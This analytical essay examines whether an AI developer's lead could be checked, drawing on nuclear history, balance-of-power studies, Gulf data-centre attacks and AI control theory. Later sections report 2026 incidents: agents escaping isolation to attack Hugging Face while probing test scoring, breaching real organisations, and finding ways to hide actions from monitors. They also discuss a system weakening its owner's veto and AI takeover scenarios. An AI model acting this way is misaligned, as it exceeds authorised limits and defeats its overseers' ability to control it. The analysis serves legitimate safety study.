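Hardly anyone knew these numbers at the time. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control, said in a 1949 speech that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs or 500 (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

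The bombs were also hard to use. According to the historian David Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), the 50 bombs of 1948 were unassembled, and 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. Only about 30 aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a military committee studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning Western Europe. By the official count, the United States did not have 133 bombs until 1949, the year its monopoly ended.

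American leaders first offered to give up their monopoly in return for international control. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. No state could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. Each plan required one side to accept a period of weakness in return for the other's promise.

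Some people in the West wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic country would not let any state it distrusted acquire the bomb, and would destroy the nuclear facilities of any that tried. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. Truman never adopted such a policy, and in 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its war college for advocating a preventive attack.

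The atomic monopoly did not let the United States dictate terms either. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut off land access to West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. He refused to transfer control of the bombs from the civilian commission to the armed forces, and supplied the city by air until the Soviet Union ended the blockade in May 1949. The bomb may have discouraged Soviet forces from shooting down the transport planes, but it did not stop Stalin from starting the blockade or tightening his hold on Eastern Europe.

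The American nuclear monopoly ended because the Soviet Union caught up. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and other spies passed on details of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949. In July, the CIA still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet project a year or two. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, so the rest of the work was mostly industrial.

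Four things therefore limited the United States: the small number of bombs, the Soviet army, American restraint, and the spread of the technology. The first three are hard to separate, because Truman might have been less patient if he had had a thousand bombs, or if the Soviet army had not been able to march into West Germany. The spread of the technology ended the monopoly, but equality took much longer. According to CNDP, the United States still had almost 13 times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union in 1960.

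An AI developer would probably overcome limits on production sooner than bomb makers did. Each bomb had to be built separately, whereas a developer can make as many copies of a finished model as it has chips to run. But the developer's technology could also spread faster, since a spy could steal the model's weights.

The biggest difference between the bomb and AGI is that American bombs did not speed up American research. The Soviet Union could take four years to copy the bomb and fall further behind only in the number of bombs it had. If automated research made AI progress three times as fast, a rival that took four years to copy a system would find that the leader had since made 12 years' worth of progress at today's pace.

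The American nuclear monopoly is a poor test of whether a rival would attack the leader. The Soviet Union had no practical way to destroy laboratories and reactors in Tennessee, New Mexico and Washington State, so we can't tell whether Stalin would have done so. China today has missiles and hackers that could reach American data centres.

### Do weaker states combine against the strongest?

Many scholars of international relations expect states to join forces or build up their own arms against any state that threatens to dominate them. They call this balancing. If it were a general law, an AI leader could expect a coalition against it even if no single rival could match it.

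The evidence for such a law came mostly from modern Europe, where coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007), Wohlforth, Little and colleagues brought together specialists on eight other international systems, covering more than 2,000 years, to test whether states had balanced against a rising power and whether this had prevented domination. They found no general tendency towards balance. Power stayed divided in some cases, but in others one state conquered or dominated the rest.

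In ancient China, for example, the state of Qin faced six major rivals. They formed several alliances against it, but these kept falling apart, and Qin conquered the last of them in 221 BC. Rome likewise came to rule the whole Mediterranean.

One reason for such failures is that each state would like the others to do the fighting. Suppose five states would each gain 30 if somebody stopped the leader, and that whoever stopped it would lose 60 in the effort. Together they would gain 150, which is more than the 60 lost. But a state that acted alone would lose 60 and gain only 30, so each waits for the others. The leader can make this worse by offering one of them a separate deal.

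Domination often failed for other reasons. Conquerors could not always govern what they had conquered, and new states sometimes entered the system from outside. AI might weaken the first limit, since a ruler with millions of loyal AI officials would find a large empire much easier to run. The second limit no longer applies, because the state system now covers the whole world.

*The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, presents the case studies at greater length. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a blog post about a review of four books on the subject, concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory. Eight systems are a small sample, however, and no weak state in them could threaten to destroy a strong state's cities within an hour. Nuclear weapons may protect states that would once have needed allies.

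In Europe, whether rivals united against the leading power also depended on whether it led on land or at sea. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) compared alliances over the last five centuries in response to the strongest army on the European continent and the strongest navy in the global maritime system. European states often formed coalitions against the leading land power, but much less often against the leading sea power. As naval power became more concentrated, coalitions against the leader became rarer and smaller, and states were more likely to ally with the leader than against it.

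Levy and Thompson's explanation is that sea powers cared more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers, so they were less threatening. There were exceptions, such as the war France, Spain and the Dutch fought against Britain during the American Revolution. But the nuclear monopoly also fits the pattern. In April 1949, while only the United States had the bomb, ten European countries joined it in NATO because they feared the Soviet army more than they feared the United States.

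Today's leading AI companies look more like sea powers. They sell access to their models, and other countries want to buy it. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other US technology. Aligning with the leader makes sense for a small country that wants chips. China has much less to gain from such a deal, but it might have trouble finding partners against the United States.

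A developer with a decisive strategic advantage would be more dangerous than any land power, because it could overthrow other governments as well as trade with them. States that understood this would have strong reasons to ally against it. But they might see the developer as a useful supplier until shortly before it could dominate them, and coalitions take time. Defeating revolutionary and Napoleonic France took seven coalitions and more than 20 years. A leader whose AI was improving itself might need to divide or reassure its rivals for only a year or two.

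### Have attacks on nuclear programmes worked?

Israel and the United States have repeatedly attacked other countries' nuclear programmes. In each case the attacker was ahead and the target was trying to catch up, so these attacks are better precedents for a leader trying to stay ahead than for a rival trying to stop the leader. They can still show how much sabotage delays a programme.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer drew on Iraqi sources for *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), and found that the attack forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult route to the bomb, through enriched uranium. But it also led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later, Iraq was close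 to being able to build a bomb. It took defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and years of intrusive inspections to end the programme.

An attack does not always provoke a greater effort. Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have built another. Iraq had more money and engineers than Syria, and a leading AI developer would have far more of both than either.

The most famous act of covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant while showing the operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges before researchers discovered it in 2010.

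Iran replaced the broken machines within months. Ivanka Barzashka argues in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the evidence of damage is inconclusive, that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during the period of the attack, and that Stuxnet may even have helped by exposing Iran's weaknesses. Stuxnet shows that a saboteur can damage a well-guarded site for months without anyone noticing, which is the kind of attack that proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction have in mind, but also that such an attack may achieve little. However, a delay of a few months might matter more in an AI race.

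### What did the strikes on Iran achieve?

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the enrichment plants they attacked as destroyed or badly damaged. President Trump said the programme had been "obliterated".

The strikes on Iran left its enriched uranium unaccounted for. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily before the strikes, but Iran has not let them back into the bombed sites. Bloomberg reports in *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* that in November 2026, 17 months after the strikes, inspectors still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. Experts think Iran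 may still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

The IAEA also does not know exactly where one of Iran's enrichment plants is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran declared the plant to the agency on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began.

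One campaign was not enough, and a second war began on 28 February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* notes that attacks hit nuclear sites again. In July, American intelligence analysts thought the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position (Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position*, 2026). By September, they believed Iran had become more confident that it could keep fighting for months, according to Ynet's *US intelligence*.

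Iran also hit back by attacking American bases and ships in the Strait of Hormuz. US officials think hackers linked to Iran were probably behind cyberattacks on more than 100 American water systems in late July. None of the cyberattacks is known to have made the water unsafe, but some caused disruptions that staff had to fix by hand.

The strikes may still have achieved their main aim for now, since it is hard to make a bomb without working enrichment plants. Iran denies that it wants a bomb. But as a result of the strikes, the attackers lost most of the information inspectors could give them, and they may have to keep attacking to maintain the delay.

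A similar strike on an AI project would leave even more behind. Iran had to hide hundreds of kilograms of uranium, while a developer could keep copies of a model's weights on a few disks in several countries. The attacker would have to destroy the chips and stop the developer from renting or buying others. The strike might also end any agreed inspections, just when the attacker most needed to know what the developer was doing.

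### What happened when Iran attacked data centres?

The 2026 war also provided the first real evidence of what happens when a state attacks data centres. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another damaged a third site, in Bahrain, by exploding nearby. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute, a data centre research firm, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, meaning one of the largest.

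AWS divides each region into at least three zones with separate buildings and power supplies, so that the region can survive the loss of one. The drones knocked out two of the three Emirati zones at once. Banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem had problems. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) nonetheless described the disruption as local and limited, unlike the global failures that software errors have caused.

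Repairs took far longer than the initial damage might suggest. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, a Czech article, summarises an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider. At one Emirati site, the drone attack disabled 14 racks of servers and affected another five. It also badly damaged the building, water from the fire-fighting got inside, and the cooling failed. Further attacks then interrupted the repairs. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline.

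By September, AWS had restored only five services at each location, with more than 130 still disrupted in the Emirates and 140 in Bahrain, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. That month the company admitted it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that most customers had already moved elsewhere; Careem did so overnight.

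AI data centres could be easier targets, because they tend to be much larger than the sites Iran hit. They are also more expensive. The Wall Street Journal estimates that they cost $50 billion or more per gigawatt. If an attack drone cost $50,000, the price of one gigawatt of capacity would buy a million of them.

Even so, the attacks have not stopped AI construction in the Gulf. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that work on more than $100 billion of large projects has generally continued, despite some delays and much higher insurance costs. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030. But OpenAI had not yet signed a lease for its planned share of a huge Emirati campus, and some developers' boards have become more cautious about new projects.

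Iran's threats have mainly changed how companies and governments plan to build data centres. In April its armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE, the first part of that campus, as a possible target and mapped its location. Reuters found that officials now expect to spread most of the five-gigawatt project across the country. They are also considering interceptors, underground halls and sites inside mountains. A second attack would do less damage, but the protection would make each data centre more expensive.

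The Gulf attacks are a limited guide to what would happen in an AI race. Iran was retaliating for a war, not trying to stop Amazon from building AGI, and said it chose the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military work there. The sites were also within range of cheap drones. Most data centres in the United States are not, and attacking them would risk a much larger war.

A leading developer would suffer more than Amazon did if it lost the data centre where it trained its best model. It could reload a saved copy elsewhere only if it had enough spare chips. A six-month interruption could use up most of an American company's seven-month lead over China.

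## Would the developers lose control of their own systems?

Guards and missile interceptors protect a data centre only from outside attacks. A developer could also lose control of the AI systems running inside it, which would limit the developer's power even if no rival, official or employee resisted.

### Why AI might absorb power

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argues that the first company or state to build superintelligence would not control it for long, if at all. He says being first would only determine who released an uncontrollable power.

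A tool gives its user power because the user decides what to do with it. Aguirre thinks this will become less true of AI as it grows more intelligent, general and autonomous. The owner will have to hand over more decisions to get the benefit, so the AI will absorb power instead of granting it. Aguirre had already argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that the combination of these three properties is what matters. AI systems at the time could be capable but narrow, general but in need of constant supervision, or autonomous but limited in scope. A system with all three at a human level could replace people altogether.

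Aguirre's definition of "meaningful human control" has five requirements:

- Comprehensibility, which means people can understand what the system is doing and why.
- Goal modification, which means they can change what it is trying to achieve.
- Behavioural boundaries, which are limits that the system stays within.
- Decision override, which means people can reverse a particular decision.
- Emergency shutdown, which means they can stop the system altogether.

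An owner might meet some of these requirements formally but not in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services without it. A ruler whose army, tax office and power grid all ran on one AI would lose most of his means of governing if he switched it off.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set goals and achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control by degrees and can lose some of it to systems far below superintelligence.

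Aguirre gives three arguments that people could not meet his requirements with a superintelligence. One is that control is adversarial. Controlling a system means stopping it from doing something it would otherwise do, and people would face a faster opponent that was better at strategy. Aguirre expects them to lose whatever constraints they began with. Weaker parties sometimes control stronger ones, as civilian governments control armies that could easily overthrow them. But soldiers disagree with each other, have careers to protect and are no cleverer than the ministers they obey.

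Another argument is that companies might not control their AI systems carefully, even if careful control is possible in principle. They are racing each other, they save money by delegating more work to AI, and the systems might spread to computers that the developer does not own.

Aguirre means his remaining argument to apply even to a perfectly aligned system, so it matters most for the question of power. He compares the system's owner to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten 40-hour working weeks. As Anthropic's Jack Clark summarizes it in *Import AI 435* (2025), well-meaning staff find ways around the boss because the company cannot wait for him.

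He could supervise little of the company's work. It would complete 50 eight-hour shifts during his own eight-hour day. If each shift required his approval for 100 decisions, he would have 5,000 to make, with less than six seconds for each, plus a backlog from the night.

The executive could set rules instead of approving each decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that limited permissions, automated monitoring and tested emergency procedures can reduce the burden on supervisors. But he would have to write rules for situations he did not understand. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that people would find it hard to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, even if it were willing to follow them. An ant colony that could give people orders might ask for food, but it could not give useful instructions about a motorway planned next to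 its nest.

OpenAI now accepts part of this. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond our control if it was vastly beyond our understanding. They proposed limiting how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, with limits that could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They offered no new evidence, but their statement is notable because their company is trying to build superintelligence.

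Aguirre allows that developers might be able to build a controllable superintelligence if they worked with extreme care, expanded its abilities gradually, and built it from formally verified systems, which come with a mathematical proof that they meet a specification. He thinks this would require them to reverse almost everything about how they work today.

### Could a superintelligence stay loyal?

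The usual reply is that a system can be more capable than its owner and still obey him. A patient who cannot follow a surgeon's reasoning can still decide whether to have the operation. If training gave a superintelligence the goal of serving its owner, it would use its greater abilities to serve him better. It could explain the important choices honestly, wait for an answer when waiting was safe, and undo anything he disliked.

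Aguirre's analogy partly depends on the company not being loyal in this way. He attributes the executive's loss of control to the combination of limits on how much information the executive can absorb, the difference in speed, and diverging goals. A perfectly loyal company would have only the first two problems. The executive would understand little of what it did, but it would still do what he wanted.

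This makes the argument a weaker reason to expect that power will limit itself. A dictator who got everything he asked for might have lost "meaningful human control" by Aguirre's definition, but his subjects would be no freer. They would benefit only if the gap in understanding made him fail, for example because he gave orders without foreseeing their consequences.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that even a benevolent system would leave its owner in charge. An owner who can override a system might stop it from achieving its goal, so the system is more likely to succeed if he is less likely to use his veto. It could make a veto less likely without harming anyone, by choosing what to tell him or by making itself so useful that overriding it seemed foolish, and he might then keep his veto for life without ever being in a position to use it.

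*The Veto Variable* states that the argument applies only to a system that regards its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. A system that treated an override as evidence about what its owner wanted, or as a way to catch its own mistakes, would have a reason to keep the veto working. Nobody has shown that training can reliably produce this attitude in a system much more capable than its trainers.

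AI researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) notes that a corrigible superintelligence would have to accept constraints it could overcome. It might accept them because it valued doing so, but giving it that value would again require solving the alignment problem. It might also accept them because it concluded that it needed people's trust to get things done.

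Historical precedents for temporary power are only partly reassuring. Roman dictators held emergency powers on the understanding that they would give them back, and modern constitutions have similar provisions. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, such powers have tended to expand and become normal when the conditions that restrained them weakened. A Roman dictator also had to live among people who could punish him, but people might be unable to punish a superintelligence.

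Other researchers think even a disloyal superintelligence would be easier to restrain than Aguirre supposes. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that the danger comes more from how much critical infrastructure a system controls than from how intelligent it is. A system that wanted more control would have to get past chokepoints, such as a bank's approval or a permit to enter a building. In the paper's simulations, the delays at these chokepoints hurt the most intelligent agents disproportionately.

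For example, suppose a human team needs 100 days of trial and error to carry out a plan, and an AI needs one. Without chokepoints, the AI is 100 times as fast. If both also have to wait 20 days for approvals, the team takes 120 days and the AI takes 21, so the AI is less than six times as fast.

But chokepoints work only while somebody maintains them, and a developer in a hurry would want to remove them. A person who wanted to seize power through AI would have an even stronger reason to remove them, since the approvals would slow him down as well as the AI.

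### How could this limit the developer's power?

The possibility of losing control could affect the developer in three ways. They have very different consequences for everyone else.

80,000 Hours suggests that fear might deter someone from trying to seize power. An executive would compare the risk with what he already had, much as a government does when it decides whether to race. If the risk deters him, the distribution of power does not change. People usually mean this outcome when they say that the danger of AI will restrain its owners.

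Unreliability might also reduce what a developer can do with its systems. An army could not let an AI command its missiles if the AI sometimes attacked the wrong targets. Supervision also takes computing power. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, a Russian article, reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring its most capable models takes about 20% as much computing power as the models use. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves about 17% less for the models. The developer would still be powerful, but less powerful than its systems' abilities suggest. These limits would restrain a reckless developer least, because it would take the fewest precautions.

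Finally, the AI might take the power itself. The developer's rule would end, but nobody else would regain power. Citizens who had lost their votes, or soldiers who had lost their jobs to robots, would have a new ruler that needed them even less than the developer did.

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, observes that a cruel dictator losing control of society differs from a democracy losing it. Some people might prefer an unknown AI to a known tyrant, though that would be a gamble on the AI's goals, and the AI could turn out to be worse than the tyrant.

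Which of these happens depends on both what the would-be ruler believes about his AI and whether he is right:

| | The AI would obey him | The AI would turn on him |
|---|---|---|
| **He trusts it** | He takes power | The AI may take power |
| **He doubts it** | He may hold back, though he could have won | He may hold back, and avoids a disaster |

Power stays dispersed only in the bottom row, where the plotter doubts his AI. That doubt protects everyone else even if he could have trusted the AI. If he trusts it wrongly, they have no protection, because power still becomes concentrated.

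### Why does better alignment weaken this check?

If alignment research succeeds, an AI will be more useful to someone plotting to seize power and less likely to take that power for itself. Successful alignment can therefore increase the risk of a human dictatorship while reducing the risk of an AI takeover.

A simple model shows how the two dangers might change. Let *r* be the chance that the AI turns on a person who tries to seize power with it. People in a position to try differ in how much risk they would accept, and their limits are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If they all know *r*, a share *r* of them are deterred and the remaining 1 − *r* go ahead. The share who end up as rulers is then

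(1 − *r*)²,

and the share who lose power to their AI is

*r*(1 − *r*).

| Chance that the AI turns on its user | Deterred | AI takes power | Person takes power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 20% | 20% | 16% | 64% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 90% |

In this model, AI that everyone knows to be treacherous is quite safe, because hardly anyone would use it to seize power. Improving it from 90% treacherous to 50% makes both AI takeovers and human takeovers more common. Further improvement makes an AI takeover less likely and a human takeover much more likely.

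Overconfidence makes matters worse. If the true chance of losing control is 50% but every developer believes it is 5%, then 95% of developers go ahead. About 48% of all developers become rulers, and another 48% lose power to their AI.

The model covers only people who are willing to seize power if the odds are good enough, and most executives and officials may not be. It ignores other obstacles to a coup. It also does not cover a misaligned AI that takes power without a plotter's help, which is the danger alignment researchers worry about most. So it gives no reason to stop working on alignment, but it does mean that a society with well-aligned AI has to rely on other checks.

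Much depends on whom the AI is aligned with. A system that reliably refused to take part in a coup would be no use to a plotter unless he controlled its training. In that case, better alignment techniques would help him replace the refusals with secret loyalty to himself.

### Trusting an AI that nobody is watching

A developer normally learns whether its AI is reliable from the many people who test it, read its records and report problems. Someone who wants to use the AI to seize power has to keep these people away, because they might discover the plot. He then loses their help in finding out whether the AI is deceiving him.

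If ten reviewers each have an independent 20% chance of noticing that a model is hiding something, the chance that at least one notices is about 89%. If the plotter reviews the model alone, the chance is 20%. He could ask other AI systems to check it, but they might share its faults, especially if the same company trained them in the same way.

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a scenario in which a chief executive already has many administrative permissions. His company has recently discovered Chinese spies, so he claims to be running a secret investigation into insider threats and asks a few submissive employees on the security and alignment teams for the access he still lacks. An intelligence explosion is under way, and secrecy already keeps the teams from talking to each other. These conditions make it easier for him to take over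 the AI, but they would also make it easier for the AI to mislead him.

The plotter would need to trust the AI even more once the plot began. It might have to lie to the board, get around security systems and design weapons, all without leaving evidence. An AI that can deceive everyone else for him has the skills to deceive him too, and he would have trained it to use them. At a company with proper oversight, staff who saw a model doing these things could stop it. To do the same, the plotter would have to abandon the plot and perhaps reveal his role in it.

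The same problem would continue after he won. If he dismissed the officials and soldiers who might have refused his orders, nobody would be left to help him against the AI. A cautious plotter might foresee this and never begin. But rulers have often trusted guards who went on to kill them, and a plotter who feared a rival was about to seize power might accept odds he would otherwise reject.

### What control failures happened in 2026?

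Developers partly and briefly lost control of some of their systems in 2026. In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review METR published in August found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

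The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. By Aguirre's requirements, OpenAI had failed to keep the agents within their boundaries, and for a week it did not understand what they had done. It then moved to contain them. The incident embarrassed OpenAI but did not become a catastrophe, because the company could still stop the agents.

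Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took the incident much more seriously than the damage alone would justify. He noted that the agents had sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That might make emergency shutdown impossible, because the agents would no longer depend on their developer's machines.

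OpenAI then reviewed what its other agents had been doing. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Associated Press had reported in September that some agents had probed US government websites.

Anthropic had similar problems. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The tests dated back to April, so some breaches may have gone unnoticed for months. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions that Claude Mythos 5 also uploaded a malicious package to a real public library of Python software.

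The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra for such behaviour. The institute ran the test in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The institute counted completed attacks, so Astra may not have been more inclined to break the rules. A weaker model might try just as often and fail. The result is worrying either way, because what a system manages to do matters to its developer as well as what it attempts.

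None of these systems is known to have tried to take power from its developer. Most of the incidents happened in hacking tests, where developers had asked the models to attack something and the models attacked the wrong thing. These incidents are better evidence that developers cannot yet keep capable agents within limits than that such agents would want to rule anyone. But for someone plotting to seize power with an AI, one that follows its own idea of the task could be nearly as dangerous as one that wants power for itself.

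### Did the developers hold back?

If the fear of losing control restrains developers, they should have slowed down after these incidents. They did, several times:

| Developer | What it held back | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks in August | Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | It resumed training without live internet access |
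| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved in September | It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and some riskier training | Several weeks in the summer | It tightened its rules for evaluations |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | November to January, at least six weeks | Smaller research continues |

OpenAI began its September pause after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The company used teams of AI agents to test its defences, and the agents found ways to escape their isolated environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding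 their actions from its monitors.

The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* quotes OpenAI's view that training its frontier models offline is now "the responsible approach". Unreliability is a real handicap for the developer here, because agents that learn from stored copies of web pages might become less useful on the live internet, where they will eventually have to work.

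An outside review was less reassuring than OpenAI's own tests. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a pilot review on 22 October that described several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

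OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. But it released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after the press reported that decision, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes. If the newer model was safe enough to release, the delay achieved its purpose. The release also shows that OpenAI kept its place at the frontier even though a control failure made it give up one version of its best model.

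Before these incidents, in February 2026, Anthropic had removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable, since a pause by one company achieves little if another carries on, but it weakens the restraint when competition is close, which is when developers are most likely to cut corners. A company that was far ahead could be careful without falling behind, but it would also have the most power to misuse.

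### The calls to slow down

In September, Amodei wrote that AI companies had to slow the pace at which they improved their models. He gave two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and the growing role of AI in building its successors. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control.

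His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

Others want a much longer delay. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the chief executive scenario, proposed in July that the world put off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

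By November, some of the companies' own staff were asking whether to go further. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the discussions and, according to Exame's summary, reported that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were better than anything on the market at mathematics, science and AI research, but harder to control in internal tests. Some might never be released. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there were reliable ways to control them.

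In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI research done by AI.

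Anthropic backed this up by delaying the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

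Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. The company made these decisions under some financial pressure. Its value reached $2 trillion on 19 November, when its shares began trading, but had fallen to about $1.3 trillion by the time Amodei announced the delay.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is not convinced that this is enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he welcomes many of the proposals but says that the outside evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. He also finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover that Anthropic could not build AI safely, and a promise to stop would have little effect if the company did not recognize when it should.

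### How much did the failures slow them down?

The interruptions lasted weeks, and new models kept coming out. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, an 11-day pause sets a developer back about 0.4 points, and a six-week delay about 1.6. Both are smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score. The actual setbacks are probably smaller than these estimates, because staff can continue other research in the meantime.

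A company that paused for six weeks could still easily lose first place, because the median lead of a top model has been about seven weeks. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It proposes common thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it could still monitor its models.

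A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so developers will probably hold back too little while the race is close. Those that do hold back may also have motives other than safety. Shared limits would protect today's leaders if newcomers found them harder to meet, and a reputation for caution helps to attract staff and customers. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up training time when they could have carried on without many people knowing.

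The record is too short to show what the developers would do after a worse failure. The 2026 incidents caused little lasting damage, and a disaster that killed people might lead to a halt lasting years. But the halt might come too late if the systems involved no longer depended on their developer's computers.

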